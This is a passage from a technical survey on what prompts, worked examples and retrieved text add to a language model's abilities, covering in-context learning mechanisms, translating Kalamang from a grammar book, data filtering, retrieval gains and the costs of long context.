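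They trained another network on four tasks (sort up, sort down, add one to each digit, add two) without indicating which task to perform. It performed one of the four more or less at random, and a prefix for any one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper network trained on the same tasks, a prefix could also produce a combination that was not in the training, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs, the best prefix reached only 1% accuracy.

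In a four-layer network, a LoRA addition reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values got 0%, so the number of trainable values doesn't explain the prefix's failure. These results support a moderate version of line 3, in which a context can bring out skills from pretraining and combine them into something new, but can't supply a missing component.

The mechanism that Petrov and colleagues proposed is less well supported in large models. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that the rule about fixed ratios applies within one layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes what the higher layers receive. Petrov and colleagues had already shown this for two layers, but argued that the effect was nonetheless more limited than that of fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes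 changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still did badly on the task. It concludes that fixed attention patterns are not why prefixes perform poorly.

Petrov and colleagues also softened their wording between versions. In the first, they wrote that such methods "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, and in the version published in 2024 they wrote that the methods "may not be able to". They had mostly studied toy problems and left open how far the limits apply to large models. One testable prediction of their theory is that a model will fail to translate into a language it has never seen, even with many translated sentences in its prompt.

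### Networks built to be prompted

Several proofs seem to suggest the opposite. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program in a simple language with instructions such as "move one cell left on tape A", "write 1" and "jump to instruction k if this cell holds 0". The transformer carries out the program by writing down each step, using its output as working memory. Without writing down the steps, such a network can't even tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even.

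The network cannot have memorised all the functions, since there are infinitely many and its weights are finite. The prompt is also finite, so it cannot list the answers when there are infinitely many inputs. In this case the prompt acts as a program, and the network already had each behaviour only in the sense that a new computer already has every program it could run.

In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, given the right prefix of vectors. For functions that turn one sequence into another, a number of layers proportional to the sequence length is enough. Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation* that the head does this without changing how it attends to the input, because attention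 can approximate smooth functions by combining the vectors in the prefix. This reconciles the result with their earlier one about attention, which it seems to contradict.

These proofs show that there is some network with a prompt for every function, but not that a given network, such as GPT-3, has one for every function. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights so that the transformer would execute their programming language, and they assumed exact arithmetic and a form of attention that looks only at the best-matching positions. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gets one of its results by putting a specially designed function into the first feed-forward layer. Training a network to predict text isn't guaranteed to produce such weights.

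Some fixed networks can't gain an ability from a prompt. Petrov and colleagues give the extreme example of a network with a feed-forward layer whose weights are all zero, which loses all information about the input, and no prefix can restore it. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes less artificial failures, in which no soft prompt can make a fixed single-layer transformer reproduce two examples that share a token.

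In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) removed the need for specially chosen weights. They proved that, with probability one, a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth ones when given a suitable soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt encodes one sample point and the function's value there. Attention compares a new input with the stored points and returns an average of the stored values, weighted towards those of nearby points.

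This is an exception to the rule that prompts only elicit skills learned in pretraining, since a random network has none. But the prompt is nearly a table of answers, and the network contributes only the comparison and the averaging, so it would be odd to say that its weights contain knowledge of the function. The table can also get very long. For a function of eight variables that changes at a limited rate, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the fifth root of the number of vectors, so halving the error takes about 32 times as many vectors. Someone also has to calculate vectors that suit those particular weights, which a person typing ordinary text can't do.

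The constructed networks show that the argument is logically invalid, because a network can have fixed weights and a fixed response to every context and still do anything computable when prompted. If a trained language model can do less than that when prompted, the reason must be what its training produced, and only experiments on trained models can show how much less it can do.

### One prompt for all questions

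Ordinary prompts consist of tokens, which are more limited than freely chosen vectors. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents several theorems about these prompts. It defines a task as a finite set of questions with their desired answers, and puts the same prompt before every question. The prompt solves the task if the model then gives the desired answers a high enough average log-probability.

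Deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length solves a given task is NP-complete, and finding the best one is NP-hard, even for a task with a single question. Nobody knows of a fast method that works in every case, and such a method would also solve a large family of other difficult problems. These are worst-case results, so useful prompts may still be easy to find in practice. But failing to find a prompt is weak evidence that none exists, so measuring reachable ability by trying out prompts gives only a lower bound.

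Yu and colleagues also proved that prompts can't make a fixed transformer solve every task if the prompt's length may grow only as some power of the answers' length. For certain sets of questions, every transformer has some set of answers that no such prompt can make it produce. Prompts much shorter than the answers fail because there are fewer of them than there are possible answers. With longer prompts, attention spreads over so many prompt tokens that the question hardly affects the output. The proof uses two questions for which the model's outputs grow more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't give each question its own answer.

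This obstacle goes away if the answers have a maximum length. For most sets of questions, one can then build a transformer that will give any chosen set of answers when given the right prompt. The universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues doesn't contradict the result either, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its special construction. One relevant difference is that its attention can pick out a single position however long the prompt is, while Yu and colleagues use ordinary attention, which gives every position some weight.

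The theorem about unsolvable tasks applies to one prompt shared by all the questions, like a chatbot's standing instructions. It doesn't directly limit retrieval, which chooses a new context for each question. For example, if a model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and answers a one-token question with one token, there are four possible rules: always 0, always 1, repeat the question, or give the opposite. A shared prompt of one token can produce at most two of these rules, because there are only two such prompts. If they produce "always 0" and "always 1", no shared one-token prompt will make the model repeat the question, but someone who can pick the prompt after seeing each question can produce all four rules.

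In this toy case, whoever picks the prompt has to know the answer already, and the model does no useful work. A search program has an easier task because it only has to find a passage that contains the answer. The model can then use the skills in its weights to read the passage.

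## What worked examples in the prompt do

Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth with no label. A language model that labels the ninth correctly may have learned from the examples how to label reviews. Or it may have been able to judge reviews since pretraining and used the examples only to identify the task. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first task learning and the second task recognition. Neither changes the model's unaided ability. Task recognition brings out a reachable ability that the model got from training, while task learning is evidence of a capacity to learn.

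One can tell them apart by shuffling the labels, which breaks their link to the inputs. A model that learns the rule from the examples should then do worse, while one that only recognises the task should do just as well, because it needs to see only some reviews and the two possible labels.

### Random, flipped and invented labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put random labels on the examples, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative". Performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. This suggests that models use examples mostly to identify the task.

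Pan and colleagues found that this depends on the size of the model. They tested GPT-3 and two other model families on 16 classification datasets, using correct labels, random labels or arbitrary symbols. With symbols, "0" might stand for "negative" in one prompt and "positive" in the next, and the prompt gave no other indication of the task. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance after eight randomly labeled examples. With symbols, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones kept improving. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct labels. Min and colleagues had mostly used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples, a range in which models learn the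 task only weakly from the examples.

Later work also weakened the original finding. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) measured the probability models gave to the right answers. Wherever correctly labelled examples helped, random labels almost always made the predictions significantly worse, and the damage grew as the prompt got longer. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, so that every positive review was labelled "negative". Small models kept labelling reviews as they had learned to in pretraining, while large models could follow the flipped labels.

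So large models do learn something from the pairs, but it may be less than a new skill. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) suggests how a model could handle reviews with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". It could use its existing ability to classify the new review as negative, find examples it would also classify as negative, and copy their label. Only the link between "bar" and negative reviews would be new. In the same paper, networks given examples of mathematical functions unlike those in their training answered with the best fit from the kind of function they already knew. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which a prompt shifts weight among pretraining tasks. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning may be an advanced form of task recognition.

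A task that models cannot have seen in pretraining is a better test. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships* includes a new author-identification task, on which models did significantly better than guessing. They may well have used stylistic features learned in pretraining, but they had to learn from the examples which features went with which author.

### Heads that copy

Examples can affect the answer only through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, which make separate comparisons and mix in separate information. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced in-context learning in small models to induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier match:

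1. A head in a lower layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it.
2. At the current token, the induction head searches for an earlier position whose record matches that token.
3. It copies information from that position, which makes the token there more probable as the next one.

Suppose a prompt contains "Zorvathine", which the model receives as the tokens "Zor", "vath" and "ine". When "Zor" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "vath" and makes it likely to come next. A model can therefore repeat a word that never occurred in its training. In the film-review prompt, when the model reaches the last "Sentiment:", the same mechanism finds the labels that followed the earlier ones. The model can get the available labels this way, but not which one fits the new review.

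### Vectors that stand for a task

Two groups found that a model can condense the examples in its prompt into a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that the model's answer often depends on the examples only through this vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such vectors to a small number of attention heads. They ran the model on many prompts with examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and averaged the outputs of those heads. When they added the result to a middle layer while the model processed a prompt with no examples, the model carried out the task. Adding two such vectors together could, to some extent, make the model carry out a combined task.

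Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that carry task vectors, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled chosen heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling the task-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy, but some heads do both jobs. In models with more than a billion weights, when they spared the main task-vector heads, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random ones.

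Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more for that measure. Induction heads may also matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many task-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed later, but they never saw the reverse.

More copying doesn't by itself make a model better at using examples. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated strings into the pretraining text of models with up to a billion weights, keeping the amount of computation the same. The models' induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in the text, became more active, but performance with examples didn't reliably improve. On simple word tasks, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. Removing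 the strongest induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random heads, possibly because some heads both copy and help the model use examples in other ways.

### Adding and removing recognition

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind task recognition and task learning. They scored each head in Llama 3 8B by whether its output pointed towards the task's labels in general or towards the correct label over the others. They then removed the top 3% of each kind and averaged the effects over seven classification datasets.

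Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels, as if the model were picking among the labels at random. When the letters of the example texts were scrambled, which leaves no rule to learn, removing the learning heads had almost no effect, but removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance.

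In the reverse experiment, Yang, Cho and Inoue saved the outputs of the recognition heads from prompts with examples and added them to prompts without any. Accuracy rose to about the level it reaches with examples. This suggests that on these tasks the model failed without examples mostly because it lacked information about which labels to use, and that the rest of the ability was already in its weights. Adding the outputs of the learning heads helped less with classification but more with writing a positive or negative film review, a task with no short list of answers to recognise.

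Written instructions can have some of the same effect as examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) made vectors from written instructions and added them to prompts that contained neither instructions nor examples. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. Only a few of the most important attention heads were the same for instructions and examples, so a model can use partly different heads to identify a task depending on how the prompt presents it.

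### Context beyond worked examples

Lampinen and colleagues argue that learning from input-output pairs is a narrow case of in-context learning, which they say occurs whenever a model has learned in training to use earlier parts of a sequence to predict later ones. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model has to use "boys" to predict a plural verb. Working out what "it" refers to requires more of the context, and following an instruction or continuing a series of measurements requires more still. They suggest that the ability to use worked examples developed from learning to predict ordinary language, such as sentences with parallel structures.

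This breadth makes the term less informative, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge the worry that it may become meaningless. They reply that a model which reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions has learned something in any useful sense of the word. Answering from the Zorvathine sentence passes this test, but other prompts improve performance without passing it. Lampinen and colleagues cite work on prompts with very large numbers of examples, in which a list of problems without solutions substantially improved results. Such a list can't teach a model the answers, though it may bring out the relevant skills.

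### A language from a grammar book

Translating into a language almost absent from a model's training is a harder test, because a model that recognises the task still can't do it without the vocabulary. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Machine Translation from One Book, around Kalamang, a Papuan language that barely appears on the web. The benchmark supplies a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025).

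*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the original benchmark's score for translation into Kalamang was 45.8 on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, later scored 59.1, higher than a person who had studied the same material.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the grammar contributed much to the result. They also thought the human comparison was flawed, since the person could have learned from the test itself. They separated the book's translated sentences and words, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, a version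 of chrF that also counts matching words and word sequences.

| Added to the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word to translate | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, the translated material alone worked as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but its lead shrank to 0.7 when the translated sentences came with word-by-word analyses. The explanations alone doubled the scores in both directions, but they also contain many Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score closely tracked how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that.

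In the same experiment, more examples helped the model translate into Kalamang, but it was more important that they contained the right words. Given a plain list of the book's 1,239 translated sentences, the model scored 26.6, far below its score with a few well-chosen sentences that took up about a twentieth of the space. Adding the benchmark's training sentences to the long list raised the score to 33.4.

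Aycock and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can use some grammar. When Gemini had to pick the real Kalamang sentence over one with its words in the wrong order, it did best overall when given the translated material plus a long list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order.

Newer work with small models gives much the same ranking. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B to translate languages other than Kalamang, with dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages in the prompt, and then tested them on Kalamang. With all three aids, the score for translating into Kalamang was 34.6 on chrF. Leaving the dictionary out of both training and testing lowered it by 8.4 points, leaving out the sentences by 7.3, and leaving out the grammar by only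 1.5.

Part of the difficulty is finding and applying the right rule. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes earlier research in which retrieving the relevant grammar rule was a bottleneck and models struggled with complicated rules even when they had them. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models complete formal grammars for invented languages, which avoided the messiness of a real grammar book. Accuracy still fell markedly as the grammars and sentences got longer. The most common mistakes were mixing up words, making them up or leaving them untranslated.

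Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model will fail to translate into an unseen language, even with many examples. In its strict form, the prediction looks wrong, since Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang more than tripled. But a translation can gain many points from correct words in the wrong arrangement. The evidence that models can look up and reuse Kalamang vocabulary is much stronger than the evidence that they can learn Kalamang grammar from a prompt.

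### Where the ability to use examples comes from

A model can store a fact and still be unable to produce it in response to examples. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to infer that each landmark is paired with its country and then recall "Greece". They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial data about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. In the training text, each subject was followed by 80 filler tokens and then one of its attributes. The pattern of the filler showed which kind of attribute was coming, much as "is located in" signals that a place will follow.

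After this pretraining, the network recalled the facts well in the usual format, but its accuracy on bare pairs was near zero. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pairs that covered half of the subjects. It learned to answer for those subjects and for the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the usual format. Fine-tuning on a slightly different format, with one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute, also worked.

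An even simpler network, with one layer and only attention, shows how this can happen. One head uses the subject to rule out every attribute that doesn't belong to it, so for the Parthenon it leaves Greece, the date of construction and so on. Another head favours all attributes of the right kind, here all countries, so only "Greece" passes both. In pretraining, the second head gets the kind of attribute from an explicit cue. After fine-tuning, it infers the kind from "Canada" and "Italy" instead, while the stored facts about subjects can stay as they are. This also explains why attributes missing from the fine-tuning were an obstacle but new subjects were not. The more distinct attributes the fine-tuning covered, the better the network did on held-out subjects.

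From the start, the network could recall facts well in the old format without help, but it couldn't use worked examples to retrieve the same facts until fine-tuning changed its weights. Fine-tuning taught it a new way to use its knowledge, but no new facts about the held-out subjects. Large language models don't necessarily need such a stage. GPT-3 could use examples straight after pretraining, and ordinary text is full of lists, tables and parallel sentences that the study's artificial text lacked. The study shows that storing facts isn't enough for a model to use examples, and that it must also learn that skill during training.

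Training can also weaken a model's ability to use examples in its prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one task at a time. Examples in the prompt usually improved the original model's performance, but they helped the fine-tuned models little and often made them worse. This is partly because a model that already performs well without examples has less to gain from them. But when asked to write summaries of, or questions about, unfamiliar kinds of text, the fine-tuned models did worse than the original even with examples.

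The kind of training seems to affect how well a model learns from its prompt. Šnajdr and colleagues compared fine-tuning on reference translations with reinforcement learning, in which the model tried several translations and was rewarded for the better ones. Both methods used the same prompts, which included dictionary entries and sample sentences. Fine-tuning worked better on the languages used in training. On Kachin, which was not used in training, the original Qwen model scored 17.7 with help in the prompt, the fine-tuned model 1.3 and the reinforcement-learning model 27.2. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's ability to learn from a prompt, while fine-tuning had almost eliminated that ability for this language.

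### When the examples are gone

Without the dictionary, sentences and grammar in its prompt, Šnajdr and colleagues' rewarded model scored 16.9 when translating into Kalamang, barely above the original model's 14.7. Training had improved its use of such material but taught it little of the language itself, so each new prompt has to supply the material again.

Someone can save a task vector and add it to later runs without the examples that produced it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that such a vector is a weighted sum of the examples, which would make it a compressed prompt. Adding it only when needed leaves the model's unaided ability unchanged. Building it permanently into a layer would change the weights and push the model towards the same task on every other prompt.

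## What retrieved text does

Retrieval doesn't change what a model can do without it. How much it improves the model's answers depends heavily on how well the model can already use a search program and a page of text.

### From question to answer

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a system with few parts, which makes the steps easy to follow:

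1. Index: They gathered 639 million documents, including web pages, textbooks, research papers and forum posts, and cut them into 1.9 billion passages. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, turned each passage into a vector.
2. Query: For each question, the encoder computes another vector.
3. Ranking: A program looks for the passages whose vectors best match the question's. The full vectors would fill 5.4 terabytes of memory, so it first searches compressed copies for up to 1,000 candidates. It then ranks those with uncompressed vectors from a stronger encoder.
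4. Insertion: The best three or ten passages go into the prompt, with the best one last, next to the question.
5. Answer: The language model reads the prompt and writes a reply.

The language model has no role here until the last step. Other designs also rely on its abilities earlier, for example to write the search query. This helps when the useful page looks nothing like the question. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) collects questions of this kind, such as coding problems where finding the right documentation requires understanding the functions involved. Reasoning about the query before searching improved retrieval by up to 12.2 points.

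Searching repeatedly doesn't always add much over searching once. In the Search-o1 system, the model QwQ 32B searches the web repeatedly while it reasons. It scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, compared with 58.1% without retrieval. Lyu and colleagues got 63.1% from the same model with a single search of their own collection.

A model can also judge how helpful each search result is. When Lyu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rate the candidate passages this way, its score rose from 53.1% to 54.6% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, but fell from 55.9% to 53.0% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. A small model may be a poor judge of which passage will help with a problem it can't yet solve.

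Combining passages with each other and with stored knowledge is harder to leave to a search program. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid a sentence in a long text saying that a character called Stuart had been vegan for years, then asked which character could not eat brandade. Answering requires the fact that brandade contains fish, which has to come from the model's weights. A search for text similar to the question also has trouble finding the sentence, which mentions neither fish nor brandade. In texts of a million characters, the search had to return over 202,000 characters to cover the evidence for such questions. A model with the fact about brandade in its weights could have searched for "vegan" instead.

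Questions that need several facts cause a similar problem. In a collection of 609 news articles, the ten best passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly with those passages and 86% when Banerjee and colleagues gave it all the relevant articles mixed with 20 others. The second condition guarantees that the evidence is present, so the difference includes all the accuracy lost to incomplete search results. The 60% is also well above the 19% of questions for which the passages held all the necessary facts, so some of the correct answers probably came from guesses or from knowledge in the weights.

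Cutting documents into passages can also remove information that a question depends on. Banerjee and colleagues asked questions that identified research papers by an author or part of the title, which most paragraphs of a paper don't repeat. Adding the paper's title and abstract to each retrieved paragraph raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.474 to 0.566 out of 1, but it scored 0.697 when given all 11 candidate papers in full. Four other models also did better with the full papers, though the test had only 38 answerable questions.

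### A topic missing from the weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) separated what a model reads in its prompt from what it already knows. They removed biology related to biological threats from the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and measured the models' knowledge of the topic with questions that are harmless in themselves.

Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific material. In both stages, the strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it used a classifier to keep documents that the list had flagged by mistake.

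| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, second stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Topic questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Topic questions, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

All three tests are closed-book, and guessing would score about 25%. Filtering lowered the model's score to about that level when it couldn't compare the answer options with each other. Its higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and the model with the strong filter still scored 49% on the removed questions.

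Further evidence suggests that the knowledge was missing from the weights rather than hidden in them. More training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on the topic. Training for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about the topic raised their scores but left them noticeably below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues note that this isn't a very large amount of training. It is less than a thousandth of the text the models had already been trained on, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't learn the topic.

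The open-book test in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. According to a summary of the work, the filtered model scored near chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Filtering the training data had therefore greatly lowered the model's unaided ability on the topic, but hardly changed its ability to use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it.

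The filtered model still performed slightly worse than the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may need knowledge in the weights as well as in the context. The gap might be larger in practice, because here the prompt always contained the right abstract and nothing that contradicted it, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. The filtered model also still had its English and most of its general knowledge, without which an abstract would be of little use.

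A model's weights can also prevent it from using retrieved text. O'Brien and colleagues further trained some models to disrupt their internal processing of a topic, and these models tended not to answer questions about it correctly, even with a relevant abstract in the prompt.

### Missing facts and missing methods

Retrieval helps when a question depends on an obscure fact, as the gains from search on BrowseComp show. Earlier work found that it did little for problems that need reasoning, or even made the results worse. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the collections used for retrieval were too narrow, since many contained only Wikipedia. The table shows two Llama models' scores, in percent, with and without ten passages from Lyu and colleagues' much broader collection.

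| Benchmark | 8B alone | 8B with passages | 70B alone | 70B with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

Retrieved passages seem to make up for missing knowledge better than for missing skill at reasoning. On MMLU Pro, retrieval closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one without retrieval. It closed about a third of the gap on MATH, and less than a fifth on AGI Eval, which contains questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. MMLU Pro draws on knowledge of 14 subjects, while many exam questions include the necessary facts and test reasoning about them.

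Retrieved text can still help a model with the method for solving a problem. A collection of maths pages and proofs raised the small model's MATH score from 46.9% to 52.7%, although the Wikipedia collection that most retrieval research uses lowered it slightly, to 46.1%. Educational texts were the most useful single source for MMLU Pro but didn't help with MATH. A page that works through a similar problem can show the model a method to apply to new numbers.

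It is harder to tell whether the model learned a method from the page or found something close to the answer. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that overlapped heavily with a test question, but differently worded versions of the same problem could remain. When they used Google Search instead, removing overlapping text lowered the MMLU Pro score from 46.4% to 42.8%, so some of the apparent benefit came from pages that repeated the test questions.

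Retrieval lowered the 70-billion-weight model's GPQA scores in physics, biology and chemistry. A model that can already solve many of these problems has less to gain from a retrieved passage and can still be misled by one. But QwQ 32B, also a strong model, gained five points on GPQA Diamond from the same collection.

Better passage selection could in principle help much more. For each question, Lyu and colleagues had the small model score 100 retrieved passages by how much each raised the probability of the correct answer, then gave it the best three. Its average on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval rose from 55.0% without retrieval to 71.2%, just above the large model's 70.1% without retrieval. This only estimates what the model could achieve with better selection, because choosing passages this way requires knowing the answer. Some of the chosen passages may also have led the model to the right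 option without explaining why it was right.

### The cost of length

Each added passage makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted irrelevant essays between the information and the question. To check that a model could still find the information, they asked it in a separate run to copy out the problem exactly. With the prompt extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B correctly copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

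The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. They then hid the filler from attention, so that the model could use only the same tokens as in the short version, spaced further apart. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the accuracy of Llama and the similar-sized Mistral model fell by at least 7.9 points on every task, and Llama's fell by 19.6 points on school maths problems. Du and colleagues link this drop to an explanation from earlier research, that some positions are much rarer than others in training.

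The larger commercial models of the time mostly lost less performance. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, but a Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU.

One remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The long prompt had kept the model from solving many problems that it could solve in a short one.

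### Misleading passages

Passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer reduce a model's accuracy more than unrelated text does. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) put one useful passage among distractors in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and varied how many of the distractors were misleading in this way. In most of the Llama and Qwen results, accuracy fell steeply at first as the number of misleading passages rose. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of misleading passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

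This happens because the model divides a fixed total of attention among the passages in its prompt. Suppose the useful passage attracts 50 units of attention, each unrelated passage 1 and each misleading passage 30. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Gao and colleagues' formula. Among 100 unrelated passages, the useful one gets 50/150 of the attention, or 33%. If ten of those 100 are misleading instead, its share falls to 50/440, or 11%. If all 100 are misleading, it falls to 50/3,050, or under 2%.

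The same calculation shows why partial filtering helps little. Replacing half of the 100 misleading passages with unrelated ones raises the useful passage's share only to about 3%. Gao and colleagues found that filtering improved accuracy mainly by shortening the prompt, and that removing misleading passages helped substantially only when almost none were left. Avoiding misleading passages during retrieval is therefore better than trying to remove them afterwards, so the quality of the search matters more than the amount of text it returns.

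### How newer models cope

Recent models can find plainly stated facts in very long texts. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among thousands of unrelated ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash combined them correctly at least 98% of the time in texts of up to a million characters. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over networks of linked items scattered through much longer prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the shortest prompts were 200,000 tokens long, the results can't show how much accuracy the models had already lost at that length.

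Over a wider range of lengths, performance still falls as prompts get longer. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, and some dropped abruptly beyond that. Models that reason before answering did better at every length and lost a smaller share of their performance as prompts grew.

Newer models are also less sensitive to unrelated text than to close imitations of the text they have to find. In *GraphNIAH*, it made no clear difference whether the filler was essays, code or Wikipedia articles. But *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) includes a task that depends on alphabetical order, and decoys that were almost in order had a large effect. When they were scattered through long lists of artificial words, the accuracy of three models fell from at least 43% to at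 most 2%. The same kind of decoy barely hurt the strongest models when the words came from natural text, which provides more clues.

Models must also be able to use the text they find. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether they can learn new material from a prompt and apply it. All the models did worse with longer material, and GPT-5.1, the most robust, solved 16.2% of the tasks at 32,000 tokens or more. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses messier, everyday material and finds that length isn't the main difficulty. GPT-5.4 solved about 22% of its tasks at the highest reasoning setting. An analysis of GPT-5.4's errors found that 79.7% involved misusing the context and 36.0% involved ignoring it, with some errors counted in both groups. So newer models have improved much more at reading through long prompts than at working with the unfamiliar material in them.

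### When a passage contradicts the weights

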